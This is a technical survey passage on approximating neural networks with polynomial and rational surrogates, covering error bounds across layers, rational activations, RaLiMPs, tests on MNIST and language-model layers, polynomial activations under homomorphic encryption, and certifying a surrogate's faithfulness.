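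When the inputs follow a single Gaussian of any covariance, we can avoid the large matrix by using Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, y, y² − 1 and y³ − 3y for a standard normal y. A Hermite polynomial of degree k in one weighted sum of the inputs is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree in all the inputs. Cutting off the Hermite series of φ(y) after degree n therefore gives the best polynomial of degree n in all the inputs. The best polynomial for a sum of neurons is the sum of the best polynomials for each neuron, so the problem reduces to curve fitting in one variable.

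### One ReLU neuron

Let z be standard normal. ReLU(z) has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and mean square 1/2, so its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.

The neuron is on half the time, so the best straight line has slope 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. It explains 0.25/0.341, or 73.3%, of the neuron's variance. The next Hermite term is (z² − 1) times E[ReLU(z)(z² − 1)]/2, which is about 0.199. Since z² − 1 has variance 2, this term adds 2 × 0.199² ≈ 0.080 and raises the share explained to 96.7%. The best quadratic is therefore about

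0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z².

The surrogate's largest error for |z| up to 2 is 0.20, at z = 0. The error is 0.49 at z = ±3, 2.7 at ±5 and 15 at ±10, and it keeps growing without limit. A standard normal variable goes beyond ±3 only 0.27% of the time, but these errors matter if someone uses the surrogate on unusual inputs or if the Gaussian is a poor model of real inputs.

Higher degrees improve the fit slowly. A cubic is no better than the quadratic, degree 6 explains 99.2%, and reaching 99.9% takes degree 26. At degree n, the unexplained share falls like n^(−3/2), compared with n^(−3) for the same corner on a bounded interval.

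With Gaussian inputs, polynomials can approximate any function of finite variance arbitrarily well in mean square, even a discontinuous one such as a step from 0 to 1 at z = 0. Every polynomial has a uniform error of at least 1/2 near the jump, but the best straight line still explains 63.7% of the variance and the best cubic 74.3%.

The rate still depends on how regular the function is. The unexplained share for the step falls only like n^(−1/2), and 99% takes a degree of about 2,600. For tanh it falls like e^(−c√n) for some constant c. A general bound comes from the same counting argument as the total-influence bound for masked text. For standard normal inputs and a Lipschitz network f,

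mean-squared error at degree n ≤ E[|∇f(x)|²] / (n + 1),

where |∇f(x)| is the steepest slope of f at x. Each Hermite term of degree k contributes k times its variance to the average squared slope, so a function with a modest average slope cannot have much variance at high degrees. A network with Lipschitz constant L has a mean-squared error of at most L²/(n + 1), whatever the number of inputs. For a single ReLU and degree 2, the bound is 0.167 and the true error is 0.011.

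### Polynomials fitted on an interval

To control the largest error instead of the average, we first find an interval that contains each neuron's weighted sum. In the first layer, we can compute this interval from the ranges of the inputs and the absolute values of the weights. In deeper layers, we can carry these bounds forward, but the intervals become wide. Recording the weighted sums on real data gives narrower intervals, but a new input may produce a sum outside them.

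We then fit a polynomial to the activation function on that interval. A truncated Chebyshev series is quick to compute and nearly as accurate as the best polynomial of the same degree. The Remez algorithm finds that best polynomial, called the minimax polynomial because it has the smallest maximum error, by adjusting a trial polynomial until its error alternates between highs and lows of equal size. Both methods work for tanh on intervals of any length, and for ReLU.

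They cannot control the polynomial outside the interval. The minimax quadratic for SiLU on the interval from −2 to 2 gives 24 at t = 10, where SiLU gives 10. Applying the quadratic again gives about 120, and a third application gives about 2,900. Once a value leaves the interval, each further layer roughly squares it.

### How errors and degrees grow with depth

Goel, Kanade and colleagues (2016), in *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time*, bounded the error of a network in which a polynomial p replaces every activation function φ. They wanted the result for a theory of which networks a computer can learn efficiently, but it applies to surrogates as well. Their network has D hidden layers and satisfies these conditions:

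- φ never changes by more than its input does.
- The absolute values of the weights into each neuron after the first hidden layer, and into the output, add up to at most W, which we take to be at least 1.
- All weighted sums into hidden neurons in the original network lie between −M and M, where M is at least 1.
- p stays within δ of φ on the interval from −2M to 2M.

Let e_l be the largest error that the replacement has caused in any weighted sum after l hidden layers. The first weighted sums come straight from the inputs, so e₀ = 0. At each later neuron, let h be the weighted sum in the original network and h̄ the one in the polynomial network. Then

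|φ(h) − p(h̄)| ≤ |φ(h) − φ(h̄)| + |φ(h̄) − p(h̄)| ≤ e_(l−1) + δ.

The next layer multiplies these errors by its weights and adds them up, so e_l ≤ W(e_(l−1) + δ). After D layers, the error in the output is at most

δ(W + W² + … + W^D) ≤ D · W^D · δ.

If ε is below 1, making δ at most ε/(D · W^D) therefore keeps the whole network's error within ε. The interval extends to 2M because the errors can push h̄ beyond M, where p must still be accurate.

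With 12 hidden layers and W = 1, the errors add up to at most 12δ. With W = 2, they can reach 8190δ, so keeping the total error to 0.1 requires δ ≈ 0.000012. If M = 1, a polynomial of degree 15 achieves this δ for tanh, but ReLU needs a degree of about 23,000. Real layers can have a much larger W. For example, a neuron with 768 inputs and weights of size 0.05 has W ≈ 38. The bound assumes that no errors cancel, so actual errors can be far smaller.

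The degrees multiply across layers regardless of the errors, so quadratic activations in 12 layers give a polynomial of degree 2¹² = 4,096. In a gated layer, the quadratic that replaces SiLU is multiplied by the second weighted sum, which makes it cubic, and 12 such layers give degree 3¹² = 531,441. Residual connections add lower-degree terms but don't remove the highest-degree ones.

A computer can still evaluate such a polynomial quickly, one layer at a time, but nobody can write out its coefficients. Cutting it down to degree 2 or 3, as NN2Poly does, makes it readable, but the error bound no longer holds. Replacing a single layer or fitting one quadratic directly to the whole network's outputs avoids this problem, because the surrogate has a low degree from the start. However, a low degree may not be enough.

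### Rational functions

Rational functions, which are ratios of polynomials, approximate |x| far better than polynomials do. Newman proved that the error of the best rational approximation of degree n is between e^(−9√n)/2 and 3e^(−√n) for n of at least 4. *Best uniform rational approximation of x^α on [0,1]* gives the leading constant 8 in the more precise estimate for large n, 8e^(−π√n). By this estimate, a rational function needs a degree of about 5 for an error of 0.01, 8 for 0.001 and 26 for one millionth. A polynomial needs degrees of about 28, 280 and 280,000 for the same errors.

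Rational functions do better because they have poles of their own, which can lie right next to a corner or a pole of the function they approximate. For example,

tanh(t) ≈ t(15 + t²) / (15 + 6t²)

uses only the terms of the Taylor series up to t⁵. At t = 2 it gives 0.974, close to the true value of 0.964, while the Taylor polynomial with the same terms gives 3.6. The denominator is zero at t = ±1.58i, almost exactly where tanh has its nearest poles.

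Rational functions approximate even more efficiently when they are composed in layers. Tang and Townsend (2026), in *Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages*, study networks whose activation functions are low-degree rationals. They credit Boullé and colleagues with showing that such a network can match a ReLU to within ε using a number of parameters of order log log(1/ε), so reducing the error from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ adds only a constant number of parameters. For GELU, Tang and Townsend prove a bound of order (log log(1/ε))³. They extend these results to whole networks by replacing one activation at a time and tracking the error through the layers, much as Goel and colleagues do. The degrees multiply across layers here too, so the result is compact only if it is kept as a network rather than expanded into a single rational function.

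Unlike polynomials, rational functions have a denominator, which may become zero at a real input. Tang and Townsend found that this can happen during training and make the gradients explode. They used absolute values to keep the denominator positive, but the resulting activation is no longer strictly a rational function.

### RaLiMPs

Sehanobish, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rationally Linearized MLPs*, published in October 2026, use rational surrogates to make trained networks smaller and faster. Their layers, called RaLiMPs, replace the activation function with a polynomial plus terms of the form

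(A + B(t − p)) / ((t − p)² + q²).

Each term has a pair of poles at p ± iq, so it stays finite for every real t as long as q isn't zero.

A neuron normally has to compute its weighted sum t = w·x before applying the activation function. Sehanobish and colleagues approximate the result by an inner product Ψ(w)·Φ(x), where Ψ depends only on the weights and Φ only on the input. They can then combine Ψ with the next layer's weights in advance, which saves memory and time. For the rational terms, they start from the identity

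1/(1 + t²) = ∫ e^(−s) cos(st) ds, with s running from 0 to infinity.

They replace the integral with a sum over a few fixed values of s, and estimate each cosine from random projections of w and x. Random projections also provide the powers of t in the polynomial part.

Their error theorem covers one neuron and any input with |t| ≤ T. Averaged over the random projections, the root-mean-square error is at most

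ε_rat + ε_quad + √(V_poly + V_rat).

Here ε_rat is the largest error of the rational function on the interval, and ε_quad is the error from replacing the integral with a sum. V_poly and V_rat are the variances of the random estimates for the polynomial and rational parts. More poles reduce ε_rat, more values of s reduce ε_quad, and more projections reduce the variances. But including larger values of s increases the bound on V_rat exponentially, so the terms are not fully independent.

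Polynomials require many projections in this scheme because a random estimate of t^n has a variance of at least (3^n − 1)t^(2n). Estimating t¹⁰ to within 10%, for example, takes about 5.9 million projections. Calculating t¹⁰ directly is trivial but doesn't separate the weights from the input. For the rational part, the number of projections depends on the distance q between the nearest pole and the real line, not on the number of poles. This is a clear advantage for smooth activation functions but a weaker one for ReLU, because matching the corner more closely requires poles closer to the real line, which raises the variance bound.

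In their largest test, Sehanobish and colleagues replaced the last eight feedforward layers of the language model Qwen3-8B. This removed 1.17 billion parameters, about 14% of the model, and sped up text generation by 6%. The table gives accuracy in percent. It includes two earlier methods, EUGen, which uses polynomial features, and SNNK, which uses Fourier features.

| Test | Original | RaLiMP | EUGen | SNNK |
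|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.0 | 71.9 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.5 | 95.2 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 90.0 | 94.5 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.3 | 51.1 | 35.4 | 42.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 67.5 | 58.1 | 46.3 | 44.8 |

RaLiMPs also worked in other kinds of networks. In a model that labels objects in 3D scans, replacing all 22 feedforward modules with RaLiMPs lowered the score on indoor scenes only from 77.57 to 77.33. In a network that solves a fluid equation, the RaLiMP version was 42% smaller and nearly matched the original, while both earlier methods did poorly.

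These results measure accuracy, not faithfulness. Sehanobish and colleagues trained the new Qwen3-8B layers and then used the original model's outputs to recover lost accuracy, so the layers are not direct conversions of the old ones. The new model scored 4.5 points higher than the original on MATH500 and 9.4 points lower on AIME 2024, so it seems to behave differently in many cases.

### What a rational surrogate costs in readability

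For the two-input SiLU network, a rational surrogate is still easy to read. Using 3u/(3 + u²) for tanh(u) turns SiLU(t) into t/2 + 3t²/(12 + t²), and the network becomes

y + 144xy / ((12 + (x + y)²)(12 + (x − y)²)).

Its largest error is 0.012 for inputs between −1 and 1, compared with 0.05 for the best quadratic in the first table. Between −3 and 3 the largest error is 0.74, compared with 6.0 for the Taylor quadratic. The formula also shows that the interaction between x and y fades as they grow, which no quadratic can show.

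With more neurons, the function is no longer this easy to read. Each neuron has its own denominator, and combining the fractions multiplies the denominators together, so a layer of 100 neurons with quadratic denominators has a common denominator of degree 200. The coefficient of xy in a polynomial describes one separate contribution to the output, but in a rational function the effect of that term depends on the whole denominator, including inputs other than x and y. The eigenvector method that Belrose and Rigg use for quadratics no longer applies to the function as a whole.

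Leaving the fractions separate keeps the formula short, but makes it a list of neurons, much like the original network. RaLiMPs are even harder to read because their coefficients multiply random combinations of all the inputs.

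## How well have polynomials matched trained networks in tests?

Test results range from close agreement to almost none, and much of the difference comes from what the polynomial had to match. Quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a small image classifier. In a language model, polynomials of degree up to 7 explained at most 26% of what a linear fit had missed. Systems that run language models on encrypted data replace activation functions with polynomials. They can do this with almost no loss of accuracy, but the polynomials often have degrees between 14 and 62.

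### Quadratics for a digit classifier

Belrose and Rigg tested their closed-form fits on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which they trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each input is an image of 784 pixels, and the network outputs a score for each of the ten digits. They saved copies of the network during training and fitted a linear and a quadratic surrogate to each. At the end of training, the quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.

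The test images were artificial samples from a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit. Belrose and Rigg had fine-tuned the quadratic by gradient descent on the same mixture, which gave it an advantage. The 95% therefore doesn't measure agreement on real digits, although people find it hard to tell such samples from real ones. An R² of 0.95 leaves a typical disagreement of 22% of the output's standard deviation, and the quadratic needs 308,505 coefficients per digit to get that close.

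The fits also show how the network changed during training. Between about 500 and 4,000 steps, the share of variance that the linear surrogate missed rose sharply, while the share that the quadratic missed hardly changed. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network was mostly learning quadratic features in this period. Both shares fell during the first few hundred steps, as if the network were getting simpler, but this dip may not mean much because it disappeared when they compared the predicted digit probabilities instead of the raw scores. In a longer run, the main patterns in the surrogates were easiest to recognise between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps, before the network began to overfit.

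Another experiment began with a singular value decomposition of the linear surrogate's 784-by-10 table of coefficients. This gives ten directions in the space of images, ordered by how strongly they affect the surrogate's outputs. Belrose and Rigg removed the strongest directions from every image in a set of real test images and ran the original ReLU network on what remained. Removing four directions cut the network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten left it close to random guessing, although people could still read the digits. The surrogates' accuracy fell at nearly the same rate as the network's.

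The network clearly depends on directions that the surrogate identifies. The experiment is weaker evidence that the surrogate's outputs closely match the network's, because a linear classifier trained directly on the digits might find equally damaging directions.

### Linear fits to language-model layers

Language models are a harder test. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced feedforward layers in six of them with polynomials of degree 1, each a linear map plus a constant. Balogh fitted each polynomial by least squares to the layer's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows how much this raised perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the actual next token. Lower perplexity is better.

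| Model | Parameters | Rise for the easiest layer | Rise for the hardest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162 million | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 405 million | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 1.9% | 513.2% |

The row for GPT-2 Medium leaves out the first layer, where Balogh calls the damage catastrophic. Balogh tested only five or six layers in each of the three smaller Pythia models.

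Most of the damage from using the linear map comes from a minority of tokens. Balogh trained a simple classifier to choose between the linear map and the full layer for each token. In GPT-2 models, it could send 25% to 56% of tokens through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Whether a token needs the full layer depends more on context than on the word itself. Balogh listed tokens that needed the full layer in one sample of Wikipedia text, then checked them in another sample, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.04.

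Balogh also replaced four layers of GPT-2 Medium with fixed linear maps and trained the rest of the model further. Perplexity fell 10.2% below the original model's, but the same kind of training without any replacement lowered it by 14.8%. A model retrained in this way is no longer a surrogate for the original.

Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, replaced a whole block, including attention, with one linear map plus a constant. Replacing the last block of GPT-2 Small this way raised perplexity from 37.2 to 45.2, while deleting the block raised it to 170. For the last block of the newer Qwen2.5-0.5B, the linear map raised perplexity from 16.2 to 22.6, and deletion raised it to 48.9. In both cases the linear map preserved most of the block's contribution to prediction, though perplexity still rose noticeably.

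A small rise in perplexity doesn't prove that a surrogate matches its layer, because residual connections carry the rest of the signal past the layer unchanged. When Balogh (2026) deleted the last feedforward layer of GPT-2 Small in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, perplexity rose by only 17%. A surrogate that always outputs zero would therefore look fairly good by this measure.

### What a linear fit leaves over

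In the same paper, Balogh tested whether higher-degree polynomials can capture what a linear map misses. For each feedforward layer of GPT-2 Small, Balogh fitted a linear map from the layer's inputs to its outputs on Wikipedia text, then subtracted the map's predictions from the outputs to get a remainder for each token. In the main test, the polynomials were fitted only on the 10% of 100,000 tokens with the largest remainders.

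The layer's input has 768 numbers. Balogh reduced these to 50 using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. These directions kept over 95% of the variance. Balogh then fitted polynomials of degrees 2 to 7 in these 50 variables to the remainder, using ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients. Balogh used 70% of the tokens for fitting and the other 30% for testing.

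In layer 9, R² never exceeded 0.06, and raising the degree lowered it. In layer 11, the last layer, R² reached at most 0.26. Adding the three tokens on either side as inputs did not help. Dividing the tokens of layer 9 into clusters and fitting a separate polynomial to each did not help either. Balogh tried five ways of clustering, and the best single cluster had an R² of 0.021.

The one exception was paragraph breaks in layer 11, where a cubic reached 0.45. Replacing the layer with that cubic at paragraph breaks lowered perplexity by 0.1%, which Balogh considers within noise.

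### Was there enough data?

The top 10% of 100,000 tokens is 10,000, so each polynomial was fitted to about 7,000. In 50 variables, a full quadratic has 1,326 terms, a full cubic has 23,426, and a full quartic has 316,251. Full polynomials of degree 3 or higher would therefore have more coefficients than tokens to fit them. Ridge regression still gives an answer, but poor results on new tokens would be unsurprising even if the layer really were a cubic. Splitting the tokens into clusters makes the shortage worse.

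Balogh also doesn't say which terms the fits contained. A full polynomial of degree 7 has 264 million terms, and storing their values for 7,000 tokens would take about 15 terabytes. Balogh may have used a method that avoids storing them, or included only powers of single variables, with no products between them.

Balogh's appendix partly answers the objection about data. It repeats the cubic fit for layer 9 with different numbers of input directions:

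| Input directions | Terms in a full cubic | R² on held-out tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 286 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 1,771 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 23,426 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 176,851 | 0.038 |

With 10 directions, 7,000 tokens are plenty for 286 coefficients, so a lack of data can't explain that result. But it is odd that R² stayed so steady, because a fit with 25 times as many coefficients as tokens should behave quite differently from one with the reverse ratio. One possible explanation is that the fits left out products between variables, in which case they had at most 301 coefficients and did not test interactions.

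Choosing which directions to keep is a separate problem, because a direction along which the inputs vary a lot need not matter to the network. In the final layer of GPT-2 Small, Quemy found that two directions carry 90% of the variance, and removing the variation along both did no harm. But keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. In the middle of the model, keeping 64 such directions and running the remaining layers as usual gave a perplexity of 130. From layer 3 onwards, later layers needed about 384 of the 768 directions to keep perplexity within 15% of normal.

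These figures describe what all the later layers need, and a single feedforward layer may need less. Still, they suggest that Balogh's 50 or 100 directions could have left out much of what the layer responds to. Using many more directions could fix this, but there would then be too few tokens to fit the polynomial. Calculating the polynomial from the layer's weights, as Belrose and Rigg do, and then testing it on real activations would avoid both problems.

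### Do the neurons act as switches?

Balogh instead argues that the layer makes nearly binary decisions and that low-degree polynomials approximate such decisions poorly. The evidence comes mainly from layer 11. Seven of its 3,072 neurons are active for most tokens, and an eighth is rarely active at the same time as any of them. When all seven are active, the eighth is active for 0.5% of tokens. When none of them is, it is active for 94.7%, and the layer's output is 2.8 times as large. Deleting the layer's output raises perplexity by 10.1% for tokens where all seven are active and by 43.3% for tokens where none is. An untrained copy of the model shows no such pattern.

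The pattern seems real, but it doesn't explain the poor fits very well. For a single neuron that outputs exactly 0 or 1 depending on the sign of a Gaussian input, a polynomial of degree 3 explains 29% of the variance that the best straight line misses, and one of degree 7 explains 50%. Perfect switches at zero would therefore allow a much higher R² than the 0.06 Balogh found in layer 9, if the polynomial had the right inputs and enough data. The clearest switching is also in layer 11, where the polynomials fit best. Balogh found no group of neurons like the seven in layer 11 when looking at layer 9, where the polynomials fit worst.

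Using eight neurons recorded only as on or off, Balogh predicted whether a token was among the most nonlinear quarter with 79.2% accuracy, about the same as with their exact activations (78.8%). This is only slightly better than always answering "no", which would be right about 75% of the time. Exact activations were clearly better for predicting the size of the layer's output, with an R² of 0.36 against 0.22. Switching off the eighth neuron by itself changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so it mostly indicates what the other neurons are doing.

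Balogh did not find the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. This is weak evidence either way, because the test used neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Index numbers are arbitrary, so neuron 2123 in one model has no special relation to neuron 2123 in another.

### Why the two results are compatible

Belrose and Rigg's R² of above 0.95 for digits and Balogh's of below 0.06 for a language model are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The first covers the network's whole output, including what a linear surrogate already explains, while the second covers only what a linear fit leaves unexplained. If a linear map explained 90% of a layer's variance and a polynomial explained 6% of the rest, the two together would have an R² of 0.906. For a single ReLU with standard normal inputs, a linear fit explains 73% of the variance and a quadratic fit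 explains 97%, so the quadratic explains 88% of what the linear fit misses.

The two tests also used different inputs. Belrose and Rigg averaged over samples from the same smooth distribution they used for fitting, so their test measures typical behaviour. Balogh used real activations and kept only the hardest cases, the tokens where the linear map had done worst.

None of these experiments gives the R² of a quadratic surrogate for the whole output of a language-model layer on ordinary text, which is the figure needed for a fair comparison with the 95%.

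### A quadratic ReLU under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital, for example, could use a company's model without showing the company any patient records. The usual scheme for neural networks, CKKS, supports only addition and multiplication, so engineers have to replace every activation function with a polynomial or a procedure built from polynomials. Each multiplication is slow and uses up some of the precision, so they have a strong reason to keep the degree low.

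Sygletos, Papatsaroucha and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Based ReLU Approximation for Homomorphic Encryption-Compatible Privacy-preserving Deep Learning Models*, replaced ReLU with

0.082 + 0.496x + 0.444x².

They first trained a smooth function to imitate ReLU on numbers taken from the embeddings of two language models, then fitted the quadratic to that smooth function. They justify the smoothing with Jackson's theorem. But smoothing can't improve the quadratic's fit to ReLU on the same data, because least squares applied directly to ReLU already gives the quadratic with the lowest mean-squared error.

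How well the quadratic matches ReLU depends on the spread of the inputs. For Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5, its mean-squared error is 0.003, about as low as any quadratic can achieve. For a standard deviation of 1, its error is 0.147, while the best quadratic for those inputs has an error of 0.011.

Sygletos and colleagues also tried higher degrees, and the mean-squared error rose from 0.057 at degree 2 to 0.78 at degree 3, 4.9 at degree 4 and 390 at degree 5. With exact least squares, the error on the data used for fitting can't rise with degree, because every quadratic is also a cubic whose leading coefficient is zero. The higher-degree polynomials were probably fitted on one range of inputs and tested on a wider one, or the calculation was numerically unstable. The figures therefore aren't evidence that degree 2 is best for ReLU.

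Sygletos and colleagues trained digit-recognition networks with each polynomial already in place. The quadratic gave 99.0% accuracy in a plain network and 99.2% in a convolutional one. Using x² instead gave 99.0% and 99.1%, even though x² fits ReLU badly at negative inputs. The other weights could adapt to each polynomial during training, so the high accuracy doesn't show that either polynomial is faithful to ReLU.

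Accuracy on digits fell from 97.3% to 68.0% under encryption. The polynomial was the same before and after, so the drop must come from the encrypted computation or from how Sygletos and colleagues set it up, not from approximation error. The encrypted scores for the five polynomials they compared were all even whole percentages between 62% and 68%, which suggests a test set of perhaps 50 images. With so few images, the differences between polynomials would mean very little.

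### GELU and SiLU in current language models

Recent work on language models uses higher-degree polynomials and gets much closer agreement. Li, Wu and Miao (2026), in *SPA*, replaced GELU in Gemma-4-E2B and SiLU in Llama-3.2-3B with polynomials, without changing any weights. Both functions satisfy A(x) − A(−x) = x, so the odd part of each is exactly x/2, and only the even part needs approximating with a polynomial in x².

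Replacing the odd part of any polynomial p with x/2 can't increase its largest error, because the new error at x is the average of the old errors at x and −x. This also explains why degree 2k + 1 never improves on degree 2k for these functions.

The table shows three versions of the SiLU polynomial. The errors are the largest that Li and colleagues measured when they tested the activation function alone under encryption. The last column gives accuracy on four multiple-choice tests combined. The original Llama model scored 63.31% on these tests.

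| Version | Between −5 and 5 | Between −20 and 20 | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | degree 6, error 0.021 | degree 30, error 0.0089 | 62.64% |
| Balanced | degree 14, error 0.00018 | degree 46, error 0.00074 | 63.41% |
| Accurate | degree 22, error 0.000002 | degree 62, error 0.00006 | 63.36% |

The errors are almost exactly what approximation theory predicts. The estimate from the poles of SiLU gives an error of 0.00018 at degree 14 on the narrower range and 0.00073 at degree 46 on the wider one. By the same estimate, reaching 0.00018 on the wider range takes degree 56, so a range four times as wide needs four times the degree. *MOAI* (2026), which describes another encrypted system, credits Cheon and colleagues with proving that for tanh the degree must grow at least in proportion to the range.

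In Gemma, the balanced version lowered accuracy by 0.04 percentage points (95% interval for the change, −0.14 to +0.07) and raised perplexity by about 0.2%. Both figures measure task performance, but because the weights were fixed and perplexity changed so little, the model's predictions can't have changed much on average.

A surrogate can still fail badly on a minority of inputs. Li and colleagues also tested the GELU approximation from NEXUS, an earlier system that uses different polynomials on different parts of the range. With it, Gemma's accuracy fell by 3 points, and the model gave no valid answer to 1,609 of the 29,536 questions. *MOAI* also reports a precision problem in this approximation. When Li and colleagues extended it to inputs between −20 and 20, its root-mean-square error was 0.32 but its largest error was 6.5.

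Li and colleagues ran these language-model tests without encryption. They left attention and normalisation unchanged, so the results show that polynomials can replace the activation functions, but not whether they can replace the whole model.

### A whole model on polynomials

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, an open-source system that runs all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B under encryption. A 128-token input took 366 seconds on one H100 graphics card. They had to replace SiLU, the inverse square root in normalisation, and the exponential and division in softmax.

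The exponential in softmax covers an enormous range, so Fan and colleagues first divide the scores by a power of two. A polynomial then only has to match the exponential on a short interval. They undo the division one doubling at a time by squaring the softmax weights and rescaling them to add up to 1, which is equivalent to doubling all the scores. For the rescaling, they use a polynomial that approximates the inverse square root.

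Fan and colleagues set the range for each polynomial by recording the smallest and largest inputs on sample text and widening that interval by a factor of 1.2. A few unusually large activations can make the range very wide, so they apply a rotation that spreads large values over many coordinates. They build the rotation into the weights so that it doesn't change what the model computes. They also check for inputs outside the range, since other text may produce them.

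The degree depends heavily on the error tolerance. With a maximum error of 0.00024 for SiLU, the degrees across the 32 layers totaled 2,048, an average of 64 per layer. Raising the maximum error to 0.0038 reduced the total to 998, or about 31 per layer.

To test how much error the model could tolerate, Fan and colleagues added random errors to the outputs of the nonlinear functions in every layer. Errors of up to 0.0023 left perplexity essentially unchanged, and errors of up to 0.0028 raised it by 0.05. These effects are far smaller than the previous section's worst-case bound for plain networks allows. With 32 layers and W = 2, that bound allows an error of 0.0023 in each activation to grow to about 19 million at the output.

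However, random errors partly cancel, while a polynomial makes the same error whenever it gets the same input. Fan and colleagues therefore use the random errors only to choose tolerances, and say the finished polynomials need a separate test of model quality.

None of this makes the model easier to interpret. If the SiLU polynomial in every layer had the average degree of 31, these polynomials alone would give the whole network a degree above 10^47.

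## Can a surrogate be certified faithful?

Certification is possible for small networks and small input regions, and harder for larger ones. A certificate is a proof that a particular polynomial stays within a stated error of a particular network. A rate guarantee, such as Jackson's theorem, shows only that a good polynomial exists. Fitting a polynomial of the same degree to sampled outputs may produce a different one, whose error the theorem does not bound.

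Goel and colleagues prove that every ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length at most 1 has a low-degree polynomial within ε of it everywhere on the unit sphere. Their learning algorithm fits a polynomial to a set of examples, but the guarantee for that polynomial is weaker because it bounds only the average loss over the distribution the examples came from.

A rate guarantee does become a certificate if we build the polynomial exactly as the proof does. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, use Bernstein polynomials in this way to approximate neural networks that control machines. A Bernstein polynomial is a weighted average of the network's values at equally spaced points, with weights that are polynomials in the inputs. For a network with d inputs between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant L, the Bernstein polynomial of degree n in each variable has an error of at most

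(L/2) · √(d/n).

With L = 1, an error of 0.1 requires degree n = 25d in each variable. For two inputs, that means degree 50, or 2,601 coefficients. The bound must hold for every network with that Lipschitz constant, so it is usually far too pessimistic. It also does not apply to polynomials found in other ways, which we have to compare with the network.

### Checking a grid of inputs

Suppose that we can run the network but not see its weights. Suppose also that the difference between network and surrogate never changes by more than L times the largest change in any single input. We divide the unit cube into small cubes of side 2δ and compare the two models at the centre of each. No input differs from the nearest centre by more than δ in any coordinate, so

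error anywhere ≤ largest error at a centre + Lδ.

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.1, the small cubes have side 0.2, so there are 5 along each edge and 5^d in total. Two inputs require 25 checks, ten require 9.8 million, and the 784 pixels of a small digit image require about 10^548.

Even with two inputs, the number of checks depends heavily on L. For inputs between −1 and 1, the SiLU network from the first section has a Lipschitz constant of 2.2 and its surrogate y + 0.76xy has one of 1.9 (both for straight-line distance), so L, the constant for their difference, is at most 4.1. A margin of 0.05 then takes 13,689 checks. But the two functions rise and fall together, and differentiating their difference shows that L is at most 0.34, which reduces the number of checks to 100. Either grid proves that the error is at most 0.1, while the true error is 0.05.

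Huang and colleagues certified controllers with two to four inputs by this method. They rely on a result that a Bernstein polynomial has the same Lipschitz constant as the function it approximates, so they need to bound only the network's Lipschitz constant. The certified errors in their tests ranged from about 0.001 to 0.023. In one case they set the grid's margin to at most 0.001 and certified an error of 0.0009995, so nearly all of that error may have come from the margin. That case used a ReLU network on a region small enough that the network may have been exactly linear there.

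### Why fewer checks are not enough

No cleverer choice of inputs can beat the 5^d checks. Imagine that we have made fewer than that, and that the network and the surrogate agreed perfectly every time. At least one of the 5^d small cubes then has no checked point in its interior. Let c be its centre, and let the true difference between the two models be

max(0, 0.1 − the largest distance from c in any coordinate).

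A bump of height 0.1 fits inside the cube and is zero everywhere else. It has L = 1 and agrees with everything we have observed, so we cannot rule out an error of 0.1. Choosing each point to check based on earlier results doesn't help, since those results were all zero. Choosing points at random doesn't help much either, because with ten inputs, a million random checks have about a 10% chance of hitting the cube that contains the bump.

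A ReLU network with about four neurons per input can compute such a bump, so knowing that the network is small does not rule one out.

Without a known L, no finite number of checks can give an upper bound on the uniform error, because the error can have an arbitrarily tall bump between the checked points if the bump is steep enough. This does not apply to a network known to be a polynomial of limited degree, which cannot have such bumps.

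Other knowledge about the network's structure can help in practice. *AMITE* (Sanchirico, Jiao and Nataraj, 2020) presents a test of whether a hardware version of a network computes the same function as its software design. The test fits a copy of the designed network to 250 noisy responses from the hardware, then converts both the design and the copy into polynomials and compares their coefficients. On networks with a few inputs and up to 125 hidden neurons, it took less than 7 seconds on average. Passing the test is good evidence that the hardware matches the design, but not proof, because the fitted copy may match the 250 responses and still differ from the hardware elsewhere.

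### Carrying a polynomial and an error through the layers

Anyone who has the weights can avoid the grid. The main tool is the Taylor model, which consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(x) − p(x) lies in I for every x in the region. Despite the name, p doesn't have to be a Taylor polynomial.

To add two Taylor models, we add their polynomials and their intervals. To multiply them, we multiply the polynomials and drop the terms above a chosen degree. The new interval must cover the dropped terms and every product that involves one of the old intervals. With these two rules and an enclosure for the activation function, we can compute a Taylor model of a network one layer at a time.

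Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, give a simple enclosure for ReLU. The Bernstein polynomial p of a convex function never falls below the function. For ReLU on an interval that contains zero, the gap is widest at the corner, where it equals p(0). Moving p down by half that amount gives

ReLU(t) = p(t) − p(0)/2, with an error of at most p(0)/2.

If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, ReLU is a straight line there and the error is zero.

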